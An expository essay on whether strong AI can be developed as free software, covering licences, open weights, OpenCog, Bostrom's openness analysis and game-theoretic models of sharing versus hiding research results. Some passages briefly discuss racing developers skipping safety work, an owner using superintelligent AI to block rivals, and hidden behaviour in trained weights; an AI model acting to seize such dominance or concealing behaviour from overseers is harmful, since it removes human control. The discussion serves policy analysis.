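# Can Strong AI Be Developed as Free Software? Open Development, Secrecy and Incentives

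## What free-software development is and what strong AI would ask of it

Free software is software that anyone may run, study, change and redistribute. "Free" refers to liberty, not price, so companies may sell free software. The programmer Richard Stallman founded the free software movement in 1983, and its first large project was the GNU operating system. Strong AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. Some people have proposed building strong AI as free software. But free-software development depends on participants publishing their work promptly, and the maker of a strong AI might gain a great deal by keeping its work secret.

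### One program, changed and passed on

Suppose Ada writes a program that forecasts grain prices. She publishes its source code, the text that programmers read and edit, and grants users the four freedoms listed in the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*: to run the program for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed copies. Ben, a grain trader, downloads the program and adds a correction for rainfall, which improves the forecasts.

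If Ada had put the program in the public domain, Ben could sell the better version without its source code, and his customers would have none of the freedoms that Ada gave him. She can prevent this with copyleft, a licence condition that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to offer it on the same terms. Copyleft relies on copyright, which Ada keeps so that she can permit copying only on that condition. The GNU Project wrote a copyleft licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), and uses it for most of its own programs, though it also accepts licences without copyleft as free.

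Ben may send his correction to Ada and ask her to include it, but she can refuse. The GNU Project explains that the freedom to distribute a changed version does not give him the right to take part in someone else's project. He can instead copy her code, publish his own version, called a fork, and develop it independently. Since anyone can do this, Ada controls only her own version of the program.

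Many people would call Ada's program open source. Open source licences grant nearly the same permissions as free software licences, and supporters of open source usually defend it on practical grounds, such as that many readers of the code find faults sooner than a few would. The GNU Project objects to this philosophy but concedes that nearly all open source programs are free software, so the label makes little difference to what Ben may do.

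### How the work gets done, and why people do it

A licence governs what people may do with a program once they have a copy. Open development is the further practice of publishing work while it is in progress, so that outsiders can use it and contribute to it. A firm that writes a program in private and then releases the finished product under the GPL has made free software without open development. An open project usually keeps its current code on a public site such as GitHub, where outsiders report faults and propose changes. A small number of maintainers control the main version and accept or reject the proposals.

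Much of this work is unpaid. *The Shifting Sands of Motivation* (Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 242 contributors in 2020, most of whom received no money. Some 93% agreed that they contributed to develop their skills, 91% for fun, 85% out of altruism, 67% for career prospects and only 28% for pay. The researchers recruited respondents largely through social media and their own contacts, so the percentages describe willing volunteers better than they describe the people who write most of the code. *What Motivates Whom?* (Nirmani, Khalajzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that, among 123 experienced practitioners, 30% of core contributors rated financial incentives as a strong motive, compared with 17% of casual or peripheral contributors.

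Firms have a much larger part in free-software development when it is measured by code rather than by number of contributors. Companies supply on average more than 90% of the code in each version of OpenStack, a set of programs for running cloud data centres, according to *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2025). According to the literature review in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024), companies share software to lower development costs, recruit engineers, spread their software and technical standards, and improve their reputation among programmers. They may also do it to weaken a competitor, because a free program undercuts a rival that charges for a similar one.

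Contributors with these motives give up little by sharing their work. A student who learns by fixing a fault loses nothing when others read the fix, and a firm that sells hosting can let its competitors have the same operating system without losing much. It is much less clear that these motives would be enough if the shared code itself determined who came out ahead.

### What goes into an AI system

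Developers create a modern AI model by training it, rather than writing it line by line as Ada wrote her program. Their code runs over a large body of data and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs improve. The weights then determine the model's behaviour. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* reports a consensus on the key elements: training data, the code for training and running the system, and the weights. An account of incentives also has to include the method and the computing power.

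| Part | What it is | Can others copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | The programs that prepare the data and carry out the training | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Data | The text, images and other material that the model learns from | Technically yes, but copyright, privacy or contracts may forbid it |
| Method | The choice and order of data, the settings, the reasons for both | Whatever the developer writes down; the rest stays in the heads of the staff |
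| Weights | The numbers that result from training | Yes, as a file |
| Computing power | Chips, electricity and time on them | No |

The last row shows the main difference from ordinary free software. The GNU Project bases part of its case on the fact that people can copy and change software far more easily than chairs, sandwiches or gasoline. Computing power, like those goods, can't be copied as software can. Its supply is also concentrated. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), finds that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in the same report, 87 came from industry and one from academia. A volunteer can contribute to Ada's program in an evening, but an evening's work doesn't pay for the computing power a training run needs.

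Even a complete recipe therefore does not give a reader the finished model. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues point out in *OPEN-1B* (2026) that following a published recipe takes substantial resources and still produces slightly different weights. The weights differ because computers round the result of nearly every addition, so the order in which they add a long list of numbers changes the last digits, and different chips add in different orders. The team, at the company Gensyn, trained a small model with the order fixed, which slowed training somewhat but let outsiders check any single step on an ordinary machine. The discrepancy hardly matters to someone who just wants an equally capable model, but it does matter to a user who wants proof that the developer trained the model as declared and added no hidden behaviour.

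Weights are the exception. Anyone who downloads them gets the result of training without paying for the computing, and needs only enough hardware to run the model. They are therefore the most valuable thing a developer can give away, and releasing them also helps competitors the most.

### Open weights and fully open models

The GNU Project defines source code as the preferred form of a program for making changes. People disagree about what this means for an AI model. Some say the source is the training code, while others, according to the European Open Source AI Index, consider the training data equally crucial.

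The Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open source software, gave its answer in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. To qualify, a developer must provide three things on open terms:

- the weights and other parameters;
- the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that filtered the data;
- information about the data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

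The third item is a compromise. The developer must describe all the data and list where others can get any that is public or for sale, but may withhold data it cannot lawfully share. A system can therefore meet the definition without being a fully open model, which is one released with its weights, training code, training data and method.

Developers who release open weights share much less. They offer the weights for download, usually without the training data or the full training method. Users can run such a model on their own machines and train it further, but they cannot see how the developer made it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives Meta's Llama models as an example. Meta releases the weights and the code that runs them, but not the code that trained them, and attaches restrictive licence conditions. A permissive licence would not supply the missing data and training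 details. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) notes that half of the ten most-used models in one survey carry a licence that the organisation approves for software. That alone does not make them open source AI.

Most of what people call open AI is of this kind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data information that the Open Source Initiative requires. Fully open models do exist, and the report's introduction praises a Swiss one. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited 41 models, with a cut-off in late August 2026, and deliberately included fourteen of the more open sort. All fourteen came with training code and with data that outsiders could reproduce, while none of the 27 open-weight models had either. The contrast is partly built in, since Islam and Zaman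 sorted the models by the availability of code and data, but the result for the open-weight models is still informative.

Their audit also followed ten families of models from one release to the next, scoring each on 24 kinds of information about its training. The score fell in 11 of 24 comparisons and rose in six. Where it fell, the later documents contained less information, though developers had not necessarily withdrawn anything. No licence can prevent this. A free licence is irrevocable for the copy a user already has, but it does not oblige the developer to publish the next version. In *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years*, David Siegel (2026) complains that today's open-weight firms make no promise to keep releasing their most capable systems.

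### What a developer gains by hiding a result

Two developers, A and B, start from the same published work, S. Developer A finds an improvement, a. If A publishes it, both can build on S + a, but if A hides it, B has only S. If B then finds and publishes its own improvement, b, developer A has S + a + b whether or not it shared a. The direct effect of A's publishing is to improve B's position without changing A's.

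Free-riding is using what others share while withholding one's own work. It gives A a timing advantage, the benefit of having or using a result before rivals do. B faces the same choice, and if both withhold their results, neither can use the other's.

A therefore has a selfish reason to publish only if publishing brings A some benefit. In ordinary software it often does, because other people test the improvement and fix its faults, and A does not have to refit a private change each time the public version is updated. Whether these benefits outweigh the timing advantage depends on how long the lead would last and what A could do with it. If B would have found the same improvement a week later, hiding it gives A only a week's lead. Formal models of such races show when each choice is better for A.

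Copyleft changes this calculation less than one might hope. The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* describes employers who want to turn a programmer's improved version of a free program into a proprietary product. When they learn that they may distribute it only as free software, they usually release it "rather than throw it away". This is the GNU Project's account of its own licence, not a measurement, and it omits a third option, which is to keep the improved program and use it privately. The GNU Project insists that users may do this "without even mentioning that they exist", referring to their changes. Stallman's *Free Software Is Even More Important Now* says that private use wrongs nobody, although the programmer misses a chance to do good. A stricter licence, the Affero GPL, covers changed versions that operators run as a service for the public. But Ben only trades on his better forecasts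 and neither distributes the program nor runs it for others, so he can use Ada's work and his own without breaking any rule.

The loophole is unimportant for a word processor, because a private improvement to one earns its owner almost nothing. Strong AI looks more like the grain program, because its owner could profit by using it for research, trading or the design of its successor without handing out a copy. Unequal computing power further complicates the incentive to publish. A small laboratory that publishes a good method may see a firm with more chips get more out of it. That firm, however, might publish willingly, knowing that few others can afford the chips to use its methods.

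Commercial value seems to pull developers towards secrecy. Observers quoted in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) noted that AI companies became secretive at about the time their models became economically useful, when a closed model might let its creator keep more of its value. Timing alone cannot establish motive, but revenue data also suggest an incentive to stay closed. The Open Source Initiative cites Mozilla figures that put open models at 20% of usage but only 4% of revenue. A firm may still recover the cost of an open model elsewhere in its business.

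Developers who close their models often give a different reason, that releasing them would be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI is unwise. Siegel concedes that releasing software hands over a capability that a paper would only describe, but he replies that closed models leak too and that concentrating them in a few firms is also dangerous. This dispute is about whether open development of strong AI would be safe, whereas the main question here is whether it can last. The two questions can have different answers, since developers might keep sharing something they ought not to share, or stop sharing something harmless because secrecy benefits them more. Safety is relevant here when it changes what developers have reason to do, as when fear of misuse persuades a developer to withhold a model that it would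 otherwise have published.

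## The first proposals to build strong AI as free software

In his short 2008 paper *Open Source AI*, Bill Hibbard argued that the people who build superhuman machines should publish the design. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had been giving away his own programs since 1989. He expected superintelligent machines to do every job better than people, which under existing law would make the machines' owners very rich and leave nearly everyone else without an income. He also warned that a small group might use AI to rule the rest of humanity.

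### Hibbard's case for an open design

Hibbard's main argument is about corruption. People who cannot judge a specialised matter leave it to an expert, as shareholders do with a chief executive, and the expert may then serve himself instead of them. The usual safeguard is transparency, which lets them see what he decides and what he stands to gain. Hibbard held that whoever designs or pays for a superhuman AI acts for all of humanity, whether they want to or not, and that the stakes would strongly tempt them to serve themselves. He wanted law and public opinion to recognise these people as humanity's agents. Transparency would then require them to open the design.

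The pressure to publish therefore comes from outside the developer. Hibbard does not claim that a developer would profit by publishing, or explain how a government would find out that a laboratory had withheld its best work. A duty to show the design also requires less than open development, because a laboratory could meet it by publishing a finished design after years of using the results in private.

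Hibbard also argued that open development would help people find errors in an AI's design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who led the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), hoped to prove mathematically that an AI would stay friendly to humans however much it changed. The researcher Shane Legg had offered a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he needed to prove only that its intentions would stay friendly. Hibbard thought this reply failed because an AI's intentions have to be held in physical machinery, so a guarantee about them is also a guarantee about the physical world. Without a proof, he wanted as many intelligent people as possible to search the design for flaws. Even with a proof, outsiders could look for mistakes in it and check that the design met its conditions.

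Hibbard had in mind a design that people can read. Nobody can read billions of weights that way, although outsiders who have them can test how the model behaves. Developers of today's open-weight models withhold most of the parts that people can read.

Hibbard also expected a hard political fight over AI, and thought open designs would set a cooperative tone by assuring the public that experts they trusted were involved in the decisions. SIAI's position puzzled him because its leader had expressed contempt for politics while insisting that AI needed strict constraints. Hibbard asked who would enforce those constraints if governments did not.

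Hibbard's evidence that openness makes people behave well was Vis5D, which he released in 1989 and describes as the first open source system for three-dimensional visualisation. None of the fears he had beforehand came true. Users were generous and helpful, and their mailing lists never had flame wars, while mistrust troubled the community around a proprietary system in his own department. Hibbard calls this evidence anecdotal. Vis5D was also an easy case for openness, because a scientist would have gained very little by withholding an improvement to it.

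### Why Hibbard expected benign developers to win

Malicious and incompetent people can also use a published design. Hibbard answers that benign and competent developers will outcompete them, and that these developers' AIs will then work to stop harmful ones. This works only if the benign developers have the time and resources, and he gives reasons to expect both.

He expected progress to be gradual up to the human level. Voters would get to know talking interfaces and household robots first, and would start to demand sensible policy. An explosive rise in intelligence might still be years or decades away after the first human-level AI, because a mind has to learn by interacting with the world. He thought that strong AI would probably appear first in a liberal democracy, that democratic governments controlled far more technology than any other institution, and that, given time to respond,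 they would win a race based on an open design.

Talking assistants reached the public before strong AI, as he forecast. His reason for expecting a long interval afterwards looks weaker now, since a developer can copy trained weights as a file and every copy starts with what the first one learned. The premise about governments also looks somewhat doubtful, because companies made nearly all of the notable models in Stanford HAI's count. A government that wanted to win with an open design would have to catch up with those companies or take control of their work.

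Hibbard conceded that humanity had arguably benefited from secrecy about nuclear and biological weapons, but he rejected the comparison with AI. Weapons are useful only for killing, and an elite that used them would destroy productive capacity and lose its legitimacy. An elite with a superintelligent AI could use it selfishly and become more powerful, and could even prevent others from developing their own. This gives the public a good reason to demand openness, but it gives the owner an equally good reason to refuse, because a machine that can keep rivals from ever catching up provides the largest possible timing advantage.

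### Goertzel and Pitt on the dangers of closed groups

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who became SIAI's director of research in 2007, shared Hibbard's suspicion of small groups. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) said they had no rigorous argument for open development, only an intuition that it was probably safer. They distrusted self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, even saintly ones. They also relied on Linus's law, a maxim of open source programmers: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." A closed project rarely gets criticism as thorough as a public one does, and outside theorists cannot find flaws in a design they have never seen.

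They also thought secrecy gave little protection. Someone might subvert the group's leaders, an outside power might seize the work by force, or a member might defect for money or power, or after a quarrel. Any of these would put the system in the wrong hands, and the public would never have had a chance to inspect it.

One objection is that terrorists could fork an open project and build something terrible. Goertzel and Pitt observed that plenty of dangerous knowledge is already public and that terrorist groups make little use of it, apparently because the people who join them can seldom turn published research into working systems. They admitted that they could not estimate how much protection this lack of skill provides. It provides none against a rival company or a state, which has the engineers that a terrorist group lacks.

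They also doubted that governments would ban work on AGI. Before a dramatic breakthrough, officials could not distinguish AGI research from ordinary, profitable AI. After a breakthrough, countries that stopped would fall behind those that continued, and a secret AGI programme would be much harder to detect than a nuclear test. The difficulty of detection also counts against Hibbard's plan, since a government cannot easily compel anyone to publish research it doesn't know about.

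Goertzel returned to the subject in *Transparent AGI* (2016), a reply to critics of a petition for transparent AI that he and Hibbard had supported. He conceded that there would be a reasonable case for secrecy if a single small trick gave anyone who knew it dramatically better performance, and if one trusted the people who held the secret. But he thought it more likely that strong AI would emerge from many components after years of incremental work. In that case, he argued, staff who changed jobs would carry the secrets with them, and a large community could maintain the parts that didn't matter to any company's business.

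Incentives also depend mainly on whether strong AI requires one decisive trick or many components. A developer who finds the decisive trick gains enormously by hiding it. Hiding one component of a hundred gives only a small lead, and the developer has to keep adapting it to everyone else's changes.

Some critics of the petition had said that big companies would buy anyone who made a significant innovation. Goertzel answered that some people cannot be bought, either because they are already rich or because they are "crazy / idealistic", and he put the people behind his own project in the second group. He added that an altruistic elite could fork a public codebase and perfect its own version. A selfish elite could do the same, and it would be free-riding if it kept the improvements to itself.

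### OpenCog and its successor

Goertzel's project was OpenCog, a free-software system intended from the start to lead to strong AI. It grew out of two earlier attempts. In the late 1990s, Webmind tried to run large numbers of pattern-recognising programs across the internet. Goertzel blames its failure on the computers and networks of the time. The company Novamente then built a more tightly organised system, which it kept proprietary. In January 2008, code from that system became the basis of OpenCog, licensed under the Affero GPL.

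OpenCog keeps its knowledge in the AtomSpace, a network database whose entries stand for concepts and the relations between them. Separate programs work on this shared database. One draws uncertain inferences, another evolves short programs that perform tasks, and a third selects which entries to focus on. The designers hoped that general intelligence would emerge as these parts interacted. By 2012 the team was applying the system to game characters, robots and conversation.

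SIAI sponsored several OpenCog researchers and engineers in 2008 but later ended its support. Students worked on the code in 2008 and 2009 through Google Summer of Code, which pays newcomers to contribute to open source projects. Later backers included the Hong Kong government, Hong Kong Polytechnic University, Jeffrey Epstein's foundation and the humanoid robot maker Hanson Robotics, which began using OpenCog in 2013. In 2017 the project became a founding member of SingularityNET, a blockchain-based network for AI services that financed itself by selling digital tokens.

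According to press coverage of that sale, more than fifty companies used OpenCog, including Huawei and Cisco. That figure does not show how heavily they used it or whether they contributed any improvements. OpenCog did not produce strong AI, and its developers eventually started again. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes a successor that keeps the old theory of mind but rewrites most of the software to run at a larger scale. Goertzel remarks in the paper that if he had thought of inventing Bitcoin, Hyperon would be far better funded.

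Robotics and Automation News reported that SingularityNET and its partners presented a first alpha, or early test version, at the Web Summit in Lisbon in November 2025. According to IT Brief Australia, the release included improved versions of the AtomSpace and of MeTTa, the project's programming language. In Electronic Specifier's *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI*, Goertzel called a breakthrough to human-level AI that year "possible, not probable". He doubted that larger language models would deliver it and listed Hyperon among the alternatives.

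OpenCog shows that some people will write software for strong AI and give it away for eighteen years, that a company will release proprietary code to get them started, and that an unusual mix of backers will pay for it. But the code gave nobody much of an advantage, so contributors had little to gain by hiding improvements, and the project never tested whether people would keep sharing once they had a lot to gain by secrecy. It is also impossible to say whether anyone developed the code further in private, which even the Affero GPL allows.

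We can learn just as little about openness from the disappointing results. Novamente's proprietary system did not become strong AI either, and a shortage of money or a mistaken theory of mind would explain OpenCog's failure as well as openness would. We can perhaps learn more from the connection with SingularityNET. The network is potentially a complementary asset, meaning that its owners profit more from it as the free software spreads. Their motive to share the software could therefore survive even if the software became valuable.

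### Who gains from shared code?

While OpenCog was looking for contributors, users of the online forum LessWrong were arguing about whether any such project should exist. In the comments on *SIAI* (2011), a review of the Singularity Institute's finances, a defender of openness said that the real danger was an organisation with dubious values getting far ahead of everyone else, and that secrecy would make this more likely. His opponent replied that such an organisation would keep its work secret whatever others did, so if well-meaning developers shared theirs, it would have all of their work as well as its own.

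The defender argued that well-meaning developers need a way to recognise one another so that they can form a large cooperative network and reach the goal first. Sharing requires a sacrifice, so it is a credible signal of good intentions. A developer who refuses to share gets a reputation for selfishness and receives no technical help from the others. The defender accepted that such a developer would still get some of their code, but thought that this would not make up for being isolated.

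Whether it does depends on what the network can withhold from a secretive developer. Anyone can read published code, so he loses only the advice, joint work and recruits that sharers keep for each other. He does better by sharing only if that help is worth more to him than his lead. The network must also be able to tell that he is withholding work. Krakovna (2016) pointed out in *Clopen AI* that it is difficult to verify how much of its technical work a company shares. A developer who publishes nine improvements and hides a tenth, which may be the most important, will still look like a generous member of the network.

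In another exchange on the forum, a critic objected that source code lets people launch an AI as well as inspect it. Many parties would then decide separately whether the safety measures were ready, and the hastiest would win. When his opponent replied that shared code would at least keep any one party from drawing far ahead, the critic listed four conditions that would all have to hold for this to protect anyone, with a probability for each:

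- AI systems never reach a point at which their abilities suddenly explode (0.4);
- no bad organisation manages to combine the shared code with secret refinements of its own (0.2);
- competing AIs stay in a stable balance of power throughout their development (0.05);
- nobody can make an AI more powerful by making its goals less stable (0.5).

If the conditions are independent, multiplying the numbers gives 0.002, or one chance in five hundred. The numbers are guesses, but his opponent's only objection to the second was that it was too high, because the opponent fully expected some organisations to keep their code secret. The opponent thought open source would make the balance of power more even anyway.

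He also pointed to forks. The developers of a free office suite had recently feared that its new owner, Oracle, would exploit their users, so they copied the code and continued independently as LibreOffice. The critic said that a fork helps people who lack good software but does not stop others from running harmful software against them. The reply was that good software is itself a means of defence. LibreOffice users hardly needed such a defence, because Oracle's version could not hurt anyone who had stopped using it.

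### Bostrom on close races and reversible openness

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, was the first long academic treatment of these scattered arguments. Bostrom uses "openness" to mean releasing source code and ideas promptly and continuously, which is close to open development. He asks whether this is good for the world, and in answering he also describes how developers would behave.

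He argues that some reasons to innovate would remain even if everyone had to share. Copying an idea takes time, so its originator still has a short monopoly and may profit in the markets from knowing what has become possible before others do. A mining company that invents a way to reach its own difficult ore gains even when others copy the method. And the most talented young researchers want to publish to show what they can do, so a laboratory that wants to hire them has to let them publish.

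His chief worry is that openness narrows the gaps between developers. If they all have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the lead. If making a finished AI safe takes another six months, a developer with a two-year lead can do the work and stay ahead, but one with a one-month lead would be overtaken by a less careful rival. A safety measure that makes the AI a hundred times slower would also be practical only for a developer with a large enough lead. Having more competitors makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards, and harder for all of them to agree to wait. A cautious leading developer who foresees this has a reason other than profit to stop sharing. Formal models are needed to work out when such a race favours sharing and when it favours secrecy.

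A closer race also makes one small group less likely to take all the benefits of advanced AI, which is what Hibbard mainly hoped to prevent. But Bostrom adds a complication and illustrates it with a toy model. Suppose building the AI takes k key ideas and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. In y years, a lone researcher finds a given idea with probability p = 1 − e^(−ry), and a team of n finds it with probability q = 1 − e^(−rny). If each has to find all k ideas without outside help, the team is (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher.

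With a team of ten, three ideas to find and ry = 0.1, p is about 0.095 and q about 0.63, so the team is about 290 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If openness has already made two of the ideas public, only one is left to find, and the team's advantage falls to less than seven times. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, but it shows how openness can help a small group to win when ideas are the bottleneck. The winner would be whoever found the last idea, kept it secret and combined it with the public ones. If computing power is the bottleneck, as its present concentration suggests, openness favours those who are already rich and powerful.

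Openness has a clearer advantage in letting outsiders examine safety. Outsiders who can study a system can also make it more powerful, but Bostrom thinks that safety may gain more. Developers get frequent, objective feedback about what their system can do and much less about whether it is safe, so they can more easily deceive themselves about safety. Outsiders may also be more willing to work on something that benefits everyone. Much of this gain is possible without publishing everything. Bostrom favours openness about safety methods and goals but doubts that openness about code is wise late in development. Krakovna similarly suggests publishing the code that defines what an AI is to optimise but withholding the code that does the optimising.

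A developer could share its work now and close later. Work published early would probably have spread anyway by the time strong AI was near, so the developer could enjoy the benefits of openness for years and still keep the power to pause at the end. Bostrom objects that this policy gives up one of the main reasons for openness. Rivals who believe they will share in the benefits of advanced AI, whoever builds it first, have less reason to put speed before safety and more reason to cooperate, but a developer who may close when it matters most can't credibly commit to sharing those benefits.

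A free licence does not solve this problem, since it binds the developer only for versions already released. An irrevocable promise to publish everything would not obviously be better, because it would take away the leader's chance to pause. That is presumably why Bostrom looks to other ways of giving competitors a stake in each other's success, such as owning each other's shares. Despite its name, OpenAI had kept the freedom to close its development. Goertzel cautioned on his website that it was not committed to open development for the long term, and Sutskever wrote in an email, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), that he expected the company to become less open as it got closer to building AI.

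## When a developer in a race gains by sharing or hiding a result

A developer who publishes early and closes later has to decide when a result has become too valuable to give away, and scientists face a similar decision. By the summer of 1958 the physicists Schawlow and Townes had worked out the principle of the laser but had not yet built one. They published the idea and won a patent on it. A rival, Gould, applied for a patent a few months later but did not get it because they had priority. But their paper also started a race among American laboratories to build a laser, and another physicist, Maiman, built the first one in May 1960. Boyer (2013), in *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?*, uses the case to ask whether a selfish researcher should publish a result that helps competitors reach the next one.

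### Boyer's chain of results

Boyer imagines two equally able scientists working through a fixed sequence of steps. In each period, each completes her current step with probability p. Whoever publishes a step first collects its whole reward, but her paper brings her competitor up to the same point. Boyer chose assumptions that make openness less attractive, because his scientists care only about their own rewards and a paper gives everything away at once.

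If every step is equally hard and earns the same reward, a scientist does better by publishing each step immediately than by saving them all for the end, however many steps there are. She gives up her lead, but she collects a guaranteed reward that her competitor might otherwise have taken. Boyer compares only these two plans, both fixed at the start, so a plan that responds to events might do better than either.

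The answer can change when the rewards are unequal. In a chain of two steps that pay v₁ and v₂, hiding the first step is better if, and only if,

v₂ > v₁ × (2 − p)/(1 − p).

When research is hard, p is small and the fraction is close to 2. The scientist should then hide step one if the reward for step two is more than about twice the reward for step one. The same fraction applies to difficulty. If the rewards are equal, she should hide step one when her chance of completing step two in any period is more than about twice her chance of completing step one. When a hard step is followed by an easy one, she can earn the second reward with little extra work, provided that nobody else gets to try.

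Boyer also asks what size of result people would publish. If a journal accepted half-steps for half the reward, selfish scientists should publish those too. He conjectures that where small rewards alternate with large ones, researchers would hold back each small result and publish it with the next large one. Free-software projects accept corrections of a few lines, so contributors seldom have to wait before sharing a small result. A company that publishes one technical report for each new AI model bundles many small results together.

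### Heesen's condition for sharing

*Re-incentivizing Discovery* (Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2016) allows for any number of researchers, unequal abilities and stages of unequal difficulty. Each researcher finishes a stage after a random time that depends on her speed. If one works three times as fast as another, she finishes her current stage first with probability 3/4, however long either has already been working. A researcher who finishes a stage may publish the result at once, hold it for a while, or keep it until she can publish several together.

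Banerjee and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody gains by being the only one to change. Take each stage's reward and divide it by the time the stage is expected to take. Immediate sharing is an equilibrium if this rate of pay, at every early stage, is at least a fraction α of the rate at any later stage, where α is the ablest researcher's share of everyone's combined ability. If she has 40% of the ability, early stages can pay as little as 40% of what later stages pay for the same work. (This version assumes that a researcher who is twice as fast as another at one stage is twice as fast at all of them.)

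Secrecy can waste a lot of work in this game. Ten equally able researchers who share their results will finish thirty equal stages in the time one of them would need for three. If only the last stage carries a reward, they will all hide their results, so each has to work through all thirty stages alone, and the project ends only when the luckiest one finishes.

There might be other equilibria besides sharing, in which case selfish researchers could settle on secrecy instead. Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, rules this out under a somewhat stricter condition. Write c_j for the credit that stage j earns and λ_ij for the speed of scientist i at that stage. Heesen's condition, which he calls Proportional Credit, is that

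c_j λ_ij ≥ c_j′ λ_ij′

for every scientist i and every pair of stages in which j comes before j′. In words, no later stage pays more for its difficulty than an earlier one. Heesen's theorem is that, under this condition, immediate sharing by everyone is the only equilibrium, for any number of stages and any number of competitors. If scientists cannot see each other's unpublished progress, anyone who hides a result while the others share lowers her own expected credit. If they can see it, other equilibria exist on paper, but they differ only in what people would do in situations that never come up.

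The scientists don't need to work this out. Heesen shows that if they play the game repeatedly, occasionally try the other choice and keep it when it brings them more credit, they end up sharing nearly all the time. He thinks this explains what the sociologist Robert Merton called the communist norm of science, the rule that findings belong to the community. More than 90% of scientists in the surveys Heesen cites recognise the norm. In his account, it can survive without altruism or enforcement, as long as early results earn enough credit.

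### A worked example with two developers

This invented example uses the rules of Heesen's game. Developers A and B are equally fast, and the project has two equally hard stages worth c₁ and c₂. A has just finished stage one. B publishes whatever it finishes.

If A publishes, it collects c₁, and both developers start on stage two with an equal chance of winning it. A can expect

c₁ + c₂/2.

If A hides the result, it works on stage two while B is still working on stage one. Half the time A finishes first, publishes everything and collects c₁ + c₂. The other half of the time B finishes stage one, publishes it and collects c₁. They then race for stage two on equal terms, which is worth c₂/2 to A. Altogether A can expect

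(c₁ + c₂)/2 + c₂/4 = c₁/2 + 3c₂/4.

On average, A therefore loses half of the first reward by hiding its result and gains a quarter of the second. A does better by hiding when c₂ is more than twice c₁, which is Boyer's threshold for hard research.

Now suppose that the result from stage one also makes research itself faster, as a better programming assistant might, and multiplies its holder's speed by k. If A publishes, both developers speed up and A still expects c₁ + c₂/2. If A hides it, A works at speed k against B's 1 and finishes first with probability k/(k + 1). Otherwise B publishes stage one, and they race for stage two at equal speed. A can then expect

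(c₁ + c₂) × k/(k + 1) + (c₂/2) × 1/(k + 1),

which is more than it gets by publishing whenever c₂/c₁ is greater than 2/k.

| c₁ | c₂ | k | A expects if it publishes | A expects if it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.625 |

When stage two goes three times as quickly as stage one (k = 3), hiding is the better choice even though both stages are worth the same. Heesen gives a numerical example in which each stage is worth 16. Before the race starts, each scientist can expect 16 if both plan to share. If only one hides, that scientist can expect 17 and the other 15. So both hide, and each can again expect only 16. By the same arithmetic, the project takes nearly a fifth longer than if both had shared.

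### Strevens and the case for a contract

Strevens (2017), in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, thinks that the race for credit discourages sharing. Anything a research programme shares before it makes a discovery may help a competitor get there first, and the winner gets all the credit. The programmes therefore face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each has a strong reason to keep its data and techniques to itself, although all would do better if everyone shared. Strevens uses mathematical models of discovery to argue that universal sharing may be advantageous and fair to all, so scientists would willingly sign a contract requiring it.

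Strevens and Heesen disagree partly because they set up the problem differently. In Heesen's game somebody always finishes the project, so the total credit is fixed and one scientist can gain only if another loses. Strevens allows for projects that nobody ever finishes. Sharing makes success more likely, which raises the total credit scientists can expect and gives everyone a reason to agree to share. Heesen grants that this setup is arguably more realistic, and he leaves open what selfish scientists would do if projects could fail and intermediate results also earned credit.

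Strevens objects that credit for intermediate results encourages scientists to share only what journals will print, leaving raw data and experimental details hidden. Heesen replies that scientists do share much less of this material, so a theory should not imply that they always share it. This seems a fair defence of his theory, but it is less reassuring about AI, where much of what a rival needs is this kind of detail: how a team filtered its data, which settings it tried, and which training runs failed. Heesen proposes giving credit for sharing such details too.

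People can also keep sharing without a contract if they expect to need each other again. Haeussler, Jiang and colleagues (2009), in *Specific and General Information Sharing Among Academic Scientists*, analyse two scientists who repeatedly ask each other for data or materials, where each stops helping for good once the other refuses. Sharing can last if each scientist expects to lose at least as much over the later rounds as she gains by refusing once. If she gains 6 by refusing and loses 2 in each later round, she needs to expect at least three more rounds.

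A race to strong AI fits this arrangement badly, because cooperation would be weakest near the end, when results were most valuable. The exchange is supposed to end when somebody wins, so the closer developers think they are to the end, the fewer rounds they expect to have left in which to punish a refusal to share. The size of the prize also increases what a developer can gain from a single refusal.

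### Where strong AI breaks the assumptions

Proportional Credit is the assumption most obviously at risk. Heesen notes that even in ordinary science, the person who completes the last stage may get a disproportionate share of the credit. If Hibbard was right that the owner of a superintelligent machine could stop others from building their own, the last stage could be worth hundreds of times as much as any earlier stage. In the invented example, a developer gains by hiding a result whenever this ratio is above 2.

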